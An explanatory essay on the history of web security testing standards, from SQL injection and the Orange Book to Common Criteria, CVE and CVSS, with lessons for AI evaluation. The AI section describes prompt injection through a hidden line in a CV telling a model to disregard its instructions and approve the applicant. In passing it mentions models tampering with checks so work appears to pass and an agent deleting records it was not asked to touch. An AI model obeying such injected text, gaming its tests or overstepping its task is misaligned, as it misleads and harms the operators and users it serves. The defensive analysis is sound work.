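# How web security testing standards emerged and what AI evaluation can borrow

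## Web vulnerabilities, security tests and AI evaluations

Web security testing standards are published agreements about how to name, look for and report the flaws that let attackers misuse websites and the software behind them. Security practitioners, companies and governments have written such standards since the 1980s, first for software in general and later for the web. Some became routine. Most publicly reported software flaws now get a CVE number, an identifier that rival security companies share. The OWASP Top 10, a short list of the main risks to websites, is familiar across the industry. Other standards fell out of use, or stayed in use for years without much evidence that certified systems were harder to break into. Governments and companies are now drafting comparable standards for artificial intelligence (AI) and face several of the same choices.

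### How input becomes a command

A web application is a program that runs on a server and answers requests from anyone's browser. When a visitor types a name into a search box, the program uses that text to look something up, usually in a database. The application has to accept text from strangers, and hostile text arrives in the same kind of request as any other text, so a firewall, which blocks unwanted network connections, offers little protection. OWASP (2004), a group devoted to web application security, warned that this made a company's own application code "part of your security perimeter".

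Most databases take their commands in a language called SQL. On Christmas Day 1998 the hacker magazine *Phrack* carried one of the early public accounts of what can go wrong, by a researcher using a pseudonym. rain.forest.puppy (1998), in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, imagined a page that finds the owner of a phone number. The visitor types 5551212, and the program pastes it onto the end of a prepared command:

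`SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone=5551212`

Now suppose the visitor types `5551212 select * from table1` instead. The database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM phonetable WHERE phone=5551212 select * from table1`

Microsoft's database server of the time ran both commands, fetching the phone record and then everything in a second table that the page was not meant to access. The web page might not display the second result, but the server had a built-in procedure for emailing results to any address.

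This is called SQL injection. It is a *weakness*, a general type of mistake that can produce thousands of *vulnerabilities*, which are specific flaws that let someone do something they should not be able to do. The faulty phone page on one site is a vulnerability.

The reliable fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never reads the text as an instruction. The industry took a long time to adopt it. When a colleague of rain.forest.puppy reported the behaviour to Microsoft, the company replied that it was not a problem. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in December 2025 that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*). Injection still ranks fifth in the 2025 OWASP Top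 10, according to CodePath's training guide *SQL Injection*, though that category includes more than SQL injection.

### Testing before 2001

In late 1996 Dan Farmer, who had co-written an early scanner called SATAN, examined about 2,200 computers on the internet, mostly out of curiosity. (A scanner is a program that automatically probes a system for known kinds of flaw.) *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996) compared prominent websites, such as those of banks, newspapers and US federal agencies, with a random group. Of the 1,734 prominent hosts, 65% had potentially serious security problems, compared with 33% of the 469 random ones. Farmer estimated that anyone who could type a few commands could break into nearly a third of the prominent hosts.

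These figures are upper limits, because Farmer did not break into any machines and so could not confirm the suspected problems. Farmer sorted the problems into two grades of Farmer's own, red and yellow, and wrote in the survey's *Conclusions and Recommendations* that no standard existed for measuring whether a machine was secure. Farmer was unsure that one was possible. No notable organisation inspected websites and gave them a "stamp of approval" either.

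Much of what Farmer checked was off-the-shelf software, which a vendor could repair. eWeek's *Security Must Be Baked In, Not Painted On* (2001), a column by someone whose firm tested websites, pointed out that nobody issues patches for the applications a company writes for its own site. Some of the people building these sites had trained as graphic designers, and the teams responsible for quality often checked only appearance and ease of use. The columnist's testers had downloaded thousands of records from clients' sites.

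In April 2002, the consultancy @stake reported on 45 "e-business" applications it had assessed for its customers. It had found nearly 500 significant defects and traced 70% of them to the design, according to InternetNews' *@stake*. *Looking for good software security stats* (Wysopal, 2004) later summarized the findings and said that users could get around the access controls in 62% of the applications. The firm sold such assessments, and its clients were hardly a random sample. Still, a scanner with a list of known flaws is poorly suited to finding the kind of defect @stake described, a bad design decision in a program that exists in only one place.

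Scanners made mistakes even with the flaws on their lists. Tripunitara, Dutta and Spafford (1999), in *Security Assessment of IP-based Networks*, ran several scanners against a network at AT&T. Some reported a vulnerable mail service on a machine where no such service was open. Another service, which was running, appeared in the results of some runs but not others. The magazine *Network Computing* tested a group of scanners on 17 common and critical vulnerabilities, and none found them all. The best, a free program called Nessus, found 15, according to a passage that readers quoted in Slashdot's *Vulnerability Assessment Scanners Comparison* in January 2001.

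Buyers could not easily tell a good scanner from a bad one, because every vendor counted vulnerabilities differently. Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the US government, had this problem when shopping for a scanner. One product claimed to check for 400 vulnerabilities and another for 200, but both covered about the same number of distinct problems, Christey recalled in Route Fifty's *CVE*, an article marking the tenth anniversary of the naming system that came out of the experience. Huger (2000), in *VVIGILANTe Security Scanner*, a mailing-list post by someone who had helped to write scanners, explained why the totals were so large. Marketing departments did what engineers called "check math", adding hundreds of policy checks, such as whether a server displayed a greeting banner, to the number of vulnerabilities they advertised.

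Even an honest vendor would have struggled to give a comparable number, because there was no agreed list to count against. In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, Mann and Christey (1999) traced one 1991 flaw in NFS, a file-sharing system, through three sources. One database called it "nfs-guess", a scanner called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and a public advisory covered it together with other flaws under a title about software patches. A search for all NFS problems returned 13 entries in one product, 20 in another and 4 in a third, and nobody could say how many flaws there really were. Route Fifty reported in *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) that security experts and system administrators "did not speak a common language".

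Names for whole classes of web flaw were just as unsettled. In February 2000 an official advisory described how attackers could get a website to pass a malicious script to another visitor's browser. In *Cross Site Scripting security issue*, Slemko (2000) used the usual name for this, "cross-site scripting", but remarked that it did not describe the problem very accurately. Two days later, in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, Hollebeek (2000) corrected press reports that had treated cross-site scripting as a single bug, mistaking a weakness for a vulnerability.

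The word "tested" had no fixed meaning either. Shostack and Blake (1999), in *Towards a Taxonomy of Network Security Assessment Techniques*, complained that the field lacked precise terminology and proposed some. They reserved "test" for a check that exploits the flaw, at least partly, and used "inference" for one that relies on indirect evidence, such as the version number a program announces. Inference is less disruptive to the system, but it can miss a real flaw if an administrator has changed the announced version number, and it can report a flaw that has already been fixed if the fix left the number unchanged. A customer who read "tested for 400 vulnerabilities" could not tell which method had been used.

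In a penetration test, skilled people, rather than software, try to break into a system with its owner's permission and report how they did it. The firms that sold these tests treated their methods as trade secrets. In *Open Source security manual* (Gross), Pete Herzog, a tester living in Spain, complained of companies with a "magic methodology" that nobody could see without buying the service and taking the report apart. Herzog said that it sometimes turned out to closely resemble the structure of a well-known scanner's report. Herzog had half believed that some company had a perfect method locked away. "But one doesn't exist", Herzog said in *Interview with Pete Herzog, OSSTMM creator* (Jankowski and Wreski, 2001). Herzog published a free manual in the hope of creating "one accepted method" for a thorough test (Herzog, 2002, *Open-Source Security Testing Methodology Manual*).

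### What a standard can fix

These complaints call for different remedies, though people call all of the remedies "standards". A shared name for each vulnerability would have helped Christey compare two scanners, but it would not have helped a customer find out what a penetration tester had skipped.

| What the standard fixes | Form it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Enumeration: an agreed list that gives each item one name | CVE |
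| Priorities | A short list of the risks to deal with first | OWASP Top 10 |
| Test methods | Testing guide: what to test and how, step by step | Herzog's manual |
| Requirements | Verification standard: a list of requirements, each of which a system meets or fails | OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard |
| Certificates for products | An assessor's statement that a product meets a standard | Common Criteria |
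| Certificates for organisations | The same kind of statement about how a business runs its systems | The payment card industry's security standard |
| Certificates for people | Proof that someone has passed an examination or met some other test of skill | Penetration testers' qualifications |

An enumeration lists items without sorting them, while a taxonomy sorts them into classes by stated rules. A taxonomy is much harder to agree on, so Mann and Christey wanted to start with a plain list. It is easy to read too much into a certificate. Hiring a certified tester does not make a shop's website certified, and a certified product can still be set up badly. Certification also raises the question of who checks the assessors. Where a body oversees and approves them, that approval is called accreditation.

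Standards also differ in why people follow them. Anyone may adopt or ignore a voluntary standard. It becomes a de facto standard once so many people have adopted it that ignoring it is awkward, even though no rule requires it. A compulsory standard is backed by a law or a contract, and often by a gatekeeper, such as a card network or a government buyer, that can refuse business to those who do not comply. A standard can move between these categories. Security vendors adopted CVE names voluntarily, and within ten years, as Route Fifty reported, they were using them where they would never have cited a competitor's names. By then the US Defense Department was among the buyers that required the security tools they bought to be compatible with CVE, which made the names compulsory for any vendor that wanted to sell to it.

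### AI evaluations and prompt injection

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. Capability evaluations measure what the system can do, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws without help. Behavioural evaluations examine what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it admits that it cannot solve a programming task or tampers with the checks so that its work appears to pass. Safeguard evaluations test how well protections against misuse withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Much of this safeguard testing is red teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail.

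Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind evaluate their own models, usually before release. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States also evaluate models, as do outside evaluators such as the non-profit METR. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Outsiders often depend on the developer for access to the models they test.

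The closest counterpart to SQL injection in AI systems is prompt injection, in which text placed in a system's input makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. The system sends the model an instruction to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, followed by the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the application. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the system reads the CV automatically.

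David C calls the comparison with the phone directory dangerous, even though a stranger's text runs as a command in both cases. A database treats commands and stored values differently, so a parameterised query can keep them separate. A language model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in its workings marks some parts as instructions and others as data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to prioritise its operator's instructions or by labelling outside text. Filtering out known attack phrases is less effective because attackers can reword them in endless ways.

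David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should limit the damage instead. For instance, a model that reads email from strangers should not have access to tools that those strangers may not use. The argument rests on how present models work, and researchers are still looking for better defences. If the argument holds, AI evaluators cannot rule out prompt injection the way website testers rule out SQL injection for a given query, by checking that the code properly applies a known fix.

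Attacks of this kind belong to AI security testing, which is one part of AI safety testing. Much of the harm that evaluators worry about involves no attacker. A model may give an honest user the wrong drug dose, or an AI agent told to tidy up a company's files may delete records it wasn't asked to touch. Web security standards were developed to deal with attackers trying to break in, so their lessons apply most directly when an AI system also faces an attacker.

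It is fairly easy to find out whether one of these standards, on the web or in AI, has lasted, because we can check whether people still maintain and use it. It is much harder to find out whether it made systems safer, because a website with no known break-ins may be well defended or may never have interested anyone capable of breaking in.

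## The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

The first large attempt to certify the security of software began more than twenty years before websites needed testing, and it was for military customers. In the late 1960s American defence agencies were moving from computers that ran one job at a time in a locked vault to machines that many people used at once. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly carried unclassified cargo and passengers, but occasionally flew secret missions. It wanted to plan both on the same mainframe and let staff without security clearances use it, so somebody had to judge whether the software could keep those staff from seeing secret information.

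A Defense Department task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation studied computer security from 1967 to 1969, and its report came out in 1970. The task force concluded that no existing technology could protect classified information on a machine open to uncleared users, and that ordinary commercial software would not help because its makers had not designed security into it. This account comes from *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). Lipner worked on the Air Force's early security projects and later ran Microsoft's secure development programme, so the history is partly a memoir.

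Ware's task force also proposed three kinds of certification, which *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) quotes at length. Design certification establishes that a product's safeguards work as intended. Installation certification establishes that the safeguards are in place where the machine is used, and that the people and procedures around it are adequate. Recertification repeats some of the checks from time to time. The big government schemes that came later provided design certification.

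In 1972 the Air Force convened a second panel, led by James Anderson and Ted Glaser. The Anderson Report recommended building systems around a *reference monitor*, software that checks every attempt to reach information, cannot be tampered with, and is small enough to analyse and test completely. The panel had good reason to want something small, because testing a large system could expose flaws but never show that it was secure. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that when one team of authorised attackers failed to break into a system, a new team could generally do it within a couple of weeks. Patches also tended to add new flaws.

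The Air Force tried to build such a system and ran out of money. Its main project collapsed in 1976, partly because some senior officers thought industry would solve any problem worth solving. A few years later Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the strategy so that the government would publish criteria and grade the products companies already sold. Lipner could not establish exactly what changed Walker's mind, but computer makers disliked the new plan less than building to a government design. Schaefer, who was chief scientist at the centre that did the grading, adds that there was a practical reason for the change, since the Pentagon's custom-built systems were getting expensive to maintain as manufacturers dropped the hardware and the people who understood the software moved on.

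### Grades from D to A1

The Defense Department set up its Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981. In August 1983 the centre published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. The criteria became a department standard in December 1985. The centre evaluated products free of charge and published a list of those that passed.

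Some of those involved wanted vendors to choose requirements from a list to suit each product. Roger Schell, the centre's deputy director, objected that purchasing officers knew how to specify a purchase but could not be expected to compare security designs, so they needed a single scale of ratings. Schell won, and a colleague modelled the labels on bond ratings.

| Class | What it required, roughly | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
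|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the product had failed to reach a higher class | – |
| C1 | Users log in and can restrict who reads their files | 1 |
| C2 | As C1, with individual accountability and a log of security events | 32 |
| B1 | Labels on data and clearances for users, which the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | Enforcement across the whole system, and a search for covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A minimal, tamper-resistant security core | 5 |
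| A1 | As B3, with a mathematically verified design | 4 |

The counts add up Lipner's yearly figures, which include repeat evaluations of the same product.

The important step is from C to B. In a C system, the owner of a file decides who may read it. In a B system, the file carries a label, such as Secret, and the system enforces the label whatever the owner wants. A program handling a Secret file therefore cannot copy its contents into an unclassified one. A covert channel is a way around this restriction. For instance, a program with access to secrets might fill and empty the disk in a pattern while an uncleared program watches the free space and decodes the message.

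*Computers at Risk* (National Research Council, 1991) describes the stages of an evaluation. The vendor first submitted a proposal. Evaluators commented during development but avoided giving advice, partly for legal reasons. They then studied the design in depth and finally tested the finished product, including by trying to break into it. Nobody could test a complex product exhaustively, so evaluators also looked for signs of careful work, such as design records and controls on who could change the code. This was a reasonable substitute, but much of the evidence was on paper, and the process rewarded paperwork. According to Lipner, vendors hired staff and contractors to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

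### Slow grades and few buyers

Evaluations could take two or three years, according to *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter in a textbook by Ross Anderson, who co-wrote *How Certification Systems Fail*. Much of the delay came from arguments about wording. For example, the C2 requirements covered access to "named objects", and evaluators and vendors could not agree on what counted as one. When evaluators asked the people who wrote the Orange Book what a passage meant, they often got conflicting answers. So the centre began issuing formal rulings, which it treated like case law. Schaefer recalls that a ruling took anything from weeks to years and always seemed to add a requirement.

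Vendors kept updating their products during evaluation, so by the time a product received its grade, the version on sale was several maintenance releases ahead of the one the centre had examined. Some vendors abandoned an evaluation because the hardware had become obsolete. The centre created a programme for carrying a grade over to new releases, but only for the lower evaluation classes.

Only 76 evaluations were completed in fifteen years, and no more than six in any year before 1994, when there were 17. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above.

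A faster process might not have saved the upper classes, because hardly anyone wanted to buy products rated that high. The Orange Book assumed that vendors would start at C2 and move up. But Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security product in 1990 for lack of a market, and IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers and gave it away to a consulting firm. Commercial customers had no use for military-style labels, and even military users struggled with them. The Naval Research Laboratory found that a message system built on these rules was almost unusable.

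The government was a less forceful customer than the scheme's designers had hoped. Schaefer recalls that when the Air Force tried to require a B2 system, a purchasing officer blocked the requirement, calling it anticompetitive because only one product had that grade. Other offices asked for far more than they needed. At least one demanded an A2 system, a class that the final text had dropped because it was beyond the state of the art.

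In 1987 a government committee told agencies processing national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Most major vendors responded by putting their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation. Features that C2 required, such as controls on who can open a file, are now common, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added these features anyway.

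A C2 grade could also mean less than buyers supposed. In 1991 the National Research Council pointed out that none of the computers graded so far had been evaluated with its networking software, although many would be connected to networks. Windows NT later earned a C2 grade that applied only to machines with no network connection and no removable disks (Schneier 2001, *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*), but most office computers had both.

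The two insiders disagree about what went wrong. Schaefer blames the slow process and a shortage of experienced evaluators, defends the all-or-nothing classes, and complains that almost nothing on the market now matches the protection of the old B2 system. Lipner thinks that the military security model was itself a dead end and that the scheme did more harm than good. Schaefer himself recalls that the centre could not persuade its director, or most of its office chiefs, to use any of the products on its list, which supports Lipner's view.

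### The Common Criteria

The American centre did not evaluate foreign companies' products, which helped push European governments to write their own criteria. Vendors that sold on both sides of the Atlantic then needed two evaluations. To replace both sets of rules, negotiators in the 1990s produced the Common Criteria, which governments signed in 1999.

The Common Criteria dropped the Orange Book's single rating scale. A *protection profile* lists the security requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall or a smart card, and anyone may propose one. The vendor then writes a *security target*, which states what it claims its product does. An *evaluation assurance level* records how rigorously the laboratory checked those claims, from only functional testing at EAL1 to a formally verified design at EAL7. A product can therefore earn a high level for modest claims if they were checked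 rigorously.

The biggest change was who paid. Under the Orange Book, the NSA evaluated products at public expense, on behalf of the government departments that would rely on them. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory. A government body accredits the laboratory, reviews its report and issues the certificate. Under the rules in force in 2006, other member countries recognised certificates up to EAL4. By February of that year, the recognition arrangement had 22 members and 247 products on its list, according to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's auditors.

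Mutual recognition spares vendors a second evaluation, but it also lets them choose a country with cheaper or more lenient evaluations. A certificate from a lenient country counts as much as one from a strict country, and *Assurance and Sustainability* says an evaluation in Germany costs perhaps three times as much as one in Hungary. In theory, a government can withdraw the licence of a laboratory that skimps on evaluations, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where that had happened. They had heard laboratories with high standards complain that they lost business.

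GAO auditors heard more favourable accounts from people who used the scheme. American officials told them that nearly every evaluation uncovered software flaws and that evaluations led to an average of two or three fixes each. Six of the seven vendors the auditors visited thought evaluation had improved their software development. Fifteen of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products reported some benefit.

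These are the opinions of participants, and the auditors found little to check them against. The American scheme had never collected figures on flaws and fixes, because laboratories had signed confidentiality agreements with vendors. A vendor could also remove a flawed feature from the evaluation but leave it in the product. Larsen, Burton and colleagues reviewed the same scheme for the Pentagon in *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (2006). They called it useful and recommended restoring it to its original scope, but could not find enough evidence on costs and benefits to make a business case. Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University, a prominent critic, accepted that evaluation did some good but told GCN (2007) that it was "not cost-effective".

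Timing remained a problem, and ten of the 18 agencies complained that the listed products were not the latest versions. From July 2002, American policy required national security systems to use evaluated products, but agencies could defer compliance case by case, including when the evaluated products did not use the most current technology. Lipner writes that by then independent researchers were regularly publishing flaws in commercial software, and that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others, but gives no figures for the comparison.

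### Two payment devices

Murdoch and colleagues analyzed two failures in detail. One involved the Ingenico i3300, a shop terminal into which customers typed their card's PIN. The protection profile for such terminals required them to resist or detect the addition of a tapping device. The researchers cut a small hole in the case and hooked a paperclip onto a wire that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. A rear compartment had room to hide the recording equipment. Criminals were already carrying out similar attacks.

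Vendors had advertised the terminal as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers asked to see the report but were refused, and they could not find out which laboratory had written it. A licensed laboratory had examined the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. The British banks' trade association ran its own version of the scheme and called such devices "evaluated" rather than "certified", but few shopkeepers would have noticed the difference.

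The IBM 4758 was a tamper-resistant computer that banks used to guard encryption keys. It really was certified, to the highest level of a separate American standard for encryption equipment, FIPS 140. Anyone who tried to open it had to get past layers of wire mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. The attack that defeated it, published in 2001, went through the software:

1. The device protected its important keys with long keys, each made of two 56-bit halves. It would export an important key only after encrypting it under another long key.
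2. To work with older equipment, it also accepted keys whose two halves were identical. These are only as strong as one 56-bit key, which an attacker could find in about two days by trying every possibility.
3. The attacker had the device create two such weak keys, and worked out both.
4. The software did not bind the halves of a key together, so the attacker could join half of one weak key to half of the other. The device accepted the result as a strong key.
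5. The attacker asked the device to export its important keys under this new key, and decrypted them.

The evaluators had examined the hardware and its core software but not the banking software that decided which keys could leave the device, because that software was outside the scope of the certificate. Ware's task force had warned in 1970 against combining certified and uncertified parts.

These cases show how little a buyer can infer from a label without knowing what the evaluators left out. They do not show that a complete Common Criteria evaluation misses obvious flaws, because neither device had gone through one. However, Ross Anderson reports in *Assurance and Sustainability* that some key-guarding devices with similar software flaws held Common Criteria certificates. People who never chose the product can also be harmed. When customers disputed withdrawals, banks cited certification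 as evidence that their systems were sound, and frequently withheld the reports that would have let an expert check.

### Where the scheme survives

Governments have since narrowed their ambitions. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the Orange Book's main subject, did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test specific features instead. In 2015 the first profiles written jointly by companies, governments and academics appeared. Their purpose was to replace the assurance levels with one agreed set of requirements for each type of product. Britain left the Common Criteria in 2019.

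The scheme is strongest in smart cards and similar security hardware, such as devices that create legally binding electronic signatures. In 2020 its catalogue listed 1,472 certified products, 85 of them at EAL6 or above. Laws and industry rules require many buyers of this hardware to demand a certificate, so vendors have a reason to pay for one. In Europe, a committee of officials from national intelligence agencies kept the evaluations honest, at least for a while. The European Union based the certification scheme it adopted in 2024 on the Common Criteria.

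Smart cards suit this kind of testing better than operating systems do. A bank card's chip does a narrow job, so it is feasible to list the attacks it must resist. The bank cannot easily repair the chip once a customer has the card, which makes a thorough examination beforehand more valuable. The certificate is also less likely to describe an obsolete version than one for an operating system that receives security patches every month.

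Even here, *Assurance and Sustainability* describes some smart-card profiles that put great emphasis on keeping the chip's design secret, although most real attacks probed the chip or measured its power consumption and did not depend on knowing the design. Smart-card makers have also pressed laboratories to require makers of rival security products to develop them on computers cut off from the internet. This seriously inconveniences companies that write their software with online tools, and Ross Anderson believes the smart-card makers intend it to.

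## CVE and CWE, the shared names for software flaws

In January 1999, Mann and Christey of MITRE proposed a much smaller standard than the Common Criteria, a single name for each software flaw that everyone would use. They had found one flaw in the NFS file-sharing system under three names. MITRE was trying to connect its scanners to its intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, and its staff had to read the descriptions to work out which entries in one product matched those in another.

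If there are *n* databases and each must match every other, somebody has to build and maintain *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mappings. For ten databases that is 45. If each database maps to one shared list instead, ten mappings are enough, and an eleventh database adds one more rather than ten. Mann and Christey tried this on four NFS flaws:

| Shared name | Flaw | CyberCop Scanner | X-Force database | CERT advisory |
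|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE1 | File handle guessing | 7009 | 77 | CA-91.21, which also covers other flaws |
| CE2 | pcnfsd | 6004 | 415 | CA-96.08 |
| CE3 | World export | 7002 | 798 | None |
| CE4 | Export list over 256 characters | 7013 | 503 | CA-94.02, which also covers other flaws |

Check 7002 in the scanner and entry 798 in the database both point to CE3, so a computer can match them to the same flaw. Mann and Christey admitted that the method loses some precision. If two entries each overlap only partly with a shared name, the list doesn't show whether they overlap with each other.

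Researchers had been trying to classify flaws for years. A good taxonomy, like the one zoologists use for animals, always puts the same thing in the same class. Bishop and Bailey's *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996) applied this standard to schemes for classifying security flaws. The existing schemes had trouble meeting it because an analyst could put the same flaw in different classes depending on how closely they looked at it.

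Mann and Christey thought the field could put off that argument. Chemists had needed names for the elements before they could organize them. Antoine Lavoisier and colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a periodic table. A list of flaws would also contain mistakes, but its maintainers could correct them later.

The CVE list was meant to link databases "and nothing more". Each entry would have a unique name and a description long enough to tell it from the others. Every extra field would give people something else to disagree about. MITRE had tried to record exactly which operating systems each flaw affected, but gave up because it lacked reliable information and could not keep track of what its own machines were running. Mann and Christey doubted that the whole industry could agree on how to record even this information.

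### Rival vendors on one board

CVE, which now stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, went public in September 1999 with 321 entries. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, by Martin, Christey and Baker, describes how in 1998 a dozen organisations each used their own label for the same flaw in phf, a phone-book program for websites. The labels ranged from "http_escshellcmd" to "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family".

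MITRE had formed an editorial board that May with 12 security vendors and research organisations. By January 2000, its members included Cisco, IBM and competitors such as Axent, BindView and Internet Security Systems, Route Fifty reported. Board members from rival companies staffed a CVE booth together at a conference for system administrators, many of whom had struggled with the same mismatched names.

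Marcus Ranum, who ran an intrusion detection company, had doubts about CVE. In a message quoted in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (Royds, 1999), he recalled being surprised to find his company in a press release that nobody had asked it about. He objected that an alert that said only "CVE-1999-0002" would mean nothing to its reader, and that a vendor might want to detect a flaw without telling its competitors. His company would have had to add more than 500 alerts to the list before it could rely on CVE names, and he expected other vendors to "wait and see". Royds complained that the board had no ordinary users on it.

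Doty (1999), who worked for Internet Security Systems, replied under the same title that the company would not replace its own database with CVE any time soon. Doty objected that CVE did not let a customer ask for all the high-risk flaws in one kind of service, but thought a common tag was useful and said that making the company's scanner searchable by CVE name was "not too hard". Taylor (2001), in *A common language for security vulnerabilities*, reports that by May 2001 Ranum was calling a common language "critical" and the intrusion detection product from Ranum's company used CVE names.

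Doty's reply probably explains much of the change. A vendor could keep its database, descriptions and severity ratings, and add one column for the CVE names. MITRE also made it easy to advertise this. To get on the public list of "CVE-compatible" products, a vendor filled in a short form stating that its product used the names or soon would. MITRE reviewed the form but did not evaluate the product. A stricter second stage, which MITRE was testing in 2002, checked that the vendor had matched its entries to the right names. MITRE kept even this stage inexpensive so that small companies and makers of free software could afford it.

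In October 1999, 15 products were being made compatible with CVE, and by May 2002 the number had risen to 81. The "CVE-compatible" label meant that a scanner used the shared names, but it didn't measure how well the scanner found flaws.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended CVE names to federal agencies in 2002, and a Defense Department agency required them in certain security products from June 2004, according to the CVE Program's *History*. By then dozens of products already used the names, so many vendors could comply easily. The Orange Book, by contrast, had expected government demand to create a market for products that hardly existed.

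Building the list was harder than adding a column. In the summer of 2000, ten organisations gave MITRE copies of their databases, with about 8,400 entries between them. Martin and colleagues described what had become of these by early 2002:

- MITRE had thrown out 2,500 as duplicates or as not really vulnerabilities or exposures.
- Another 3,900 were too vague to use without more information.
- It had set aside 1,100 for further study, many of them about insecure settings rather than faulty code.
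- The remaining 900 boiled down to 563 distinct candidates.

A program compared the wording of each submission with everything already on file and showed an analyst the closest matches, usually ten. The analyst decided which described the same flaw. Under the rules of the time, two similar mistakes in the same version of a product usually shared one CVE number, while mistakes of different types got separate numbers, so the number of CVE entries doesn't exactly match the number of mistakes.

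Board members then voted on each candidate. By May 2002 the list had 2,032 official entries and 2,325 candidates still under review, and some candidates seemed likely never to become entries because no board member could confirm them. Each promotion also changed the flaw's name, for example from CAN-1999-0067 to CVE-1999-0067, so every compatible product had to be updated. MITRE dropped the CAN prefix in 2005.

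### From finder to published number

MITRE could not examine every new flaw itself, so it began giving blocks of numbers to other organisations, mainly large software vendors and neutral response teams. These *numbering authorities* assign numbers without telling MITRE what the flaw is, which leaves one fewer party to leak it. There were more than 460 of them in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025). A flaw now typically reaches the list like this:

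1. Someone finds the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University if the vendor is hard to reach.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and reserves a CVE number. If the vendor is not a numbering authority, another authority does this.
3. The vendor prepares a fix, and the parties agree on a date for publication. Everyone involved uses the same number in the meantime, while the public entry stays blank.
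4. On the agreed date the vendor releases the fix and an advisory with the number in it. The finder often publishes an account too.
5. The numbering authority fills in the public record, and makers of scanners write checks for the flaw.

This practice, called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, gives customers a chance to install a fix at about the time attackers learn of the flaw. But a vendor may be in no hurry to fix a flaw the public doesn't know about, so many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish regardless.

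The finder may also get no useful answer. In June 2026 the security company Adversa AI told xAI about an attack that leaked users' conversations from xAI's AI system. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details or timetable. Adversa wrote again twice in August and published its findings on August 20, eleven weeks after the first report. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a disclose.io newsletter that campaigns for such disclosure programmes, describes the case.

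Governments have begun to push vendors. In July 2026, American agencies and partners in Japan, Britain and the Netherlands issued guidance on how to run a disclosure programme (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). European Union law goes further: since September 11, 2026, it has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours.

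Many website flaws never get a CVE number. CVE mostly covers products that many organisations use, and a mistake in the code a company wrote for its own site usually affects only that site. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for CVE, told federal agencies that CVE is "not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities". It said that web application flaws often do not qualify and that agencies should fix them anyway. *Policy Pulse* points out that these flaws are among the most common findings in disclosure programmes, and that any measure of security based on CVE numbers leaves them out.

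### Weakness types and severity scores

In 2006 MITRE published the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which gives each type of software flaw a number. SQL injection is CWE-89, and cross-site scripting is CWE-79. The faulty phone page on one company's website has no CVE number, but a tester can report it as CWE-89, and a programmer can look up how the flaw arises and how to avoid it.

Despite its name, CWE is partly a taxonomy. SQL injection sits under a broader entry for injection in general, which also covers commands inserted into other kinds of program. CWE draws in part on the flaws already in CVE, so the list came before the classification, as Mann and Christey had recommended. CWE also avoided some of the old arguments by letting an entry have more than one parent and offering separate views for researchers and software developers.

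CVE's users also wanted to know how severe each flaw was. MITRE had refused to add risk levels or information about fixes because this would have meant more work and competition with companies that sold vulnerability databases. In 2005, NIST opened the National Vulnerability Database, which copies the CVE list and adds severity scores, weakness types and the products affected. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which also dates from 2005 and is now managed by FIRST, an association of incident response teams.

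CVSS rates a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, the basic score for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

`impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))`

`exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI`

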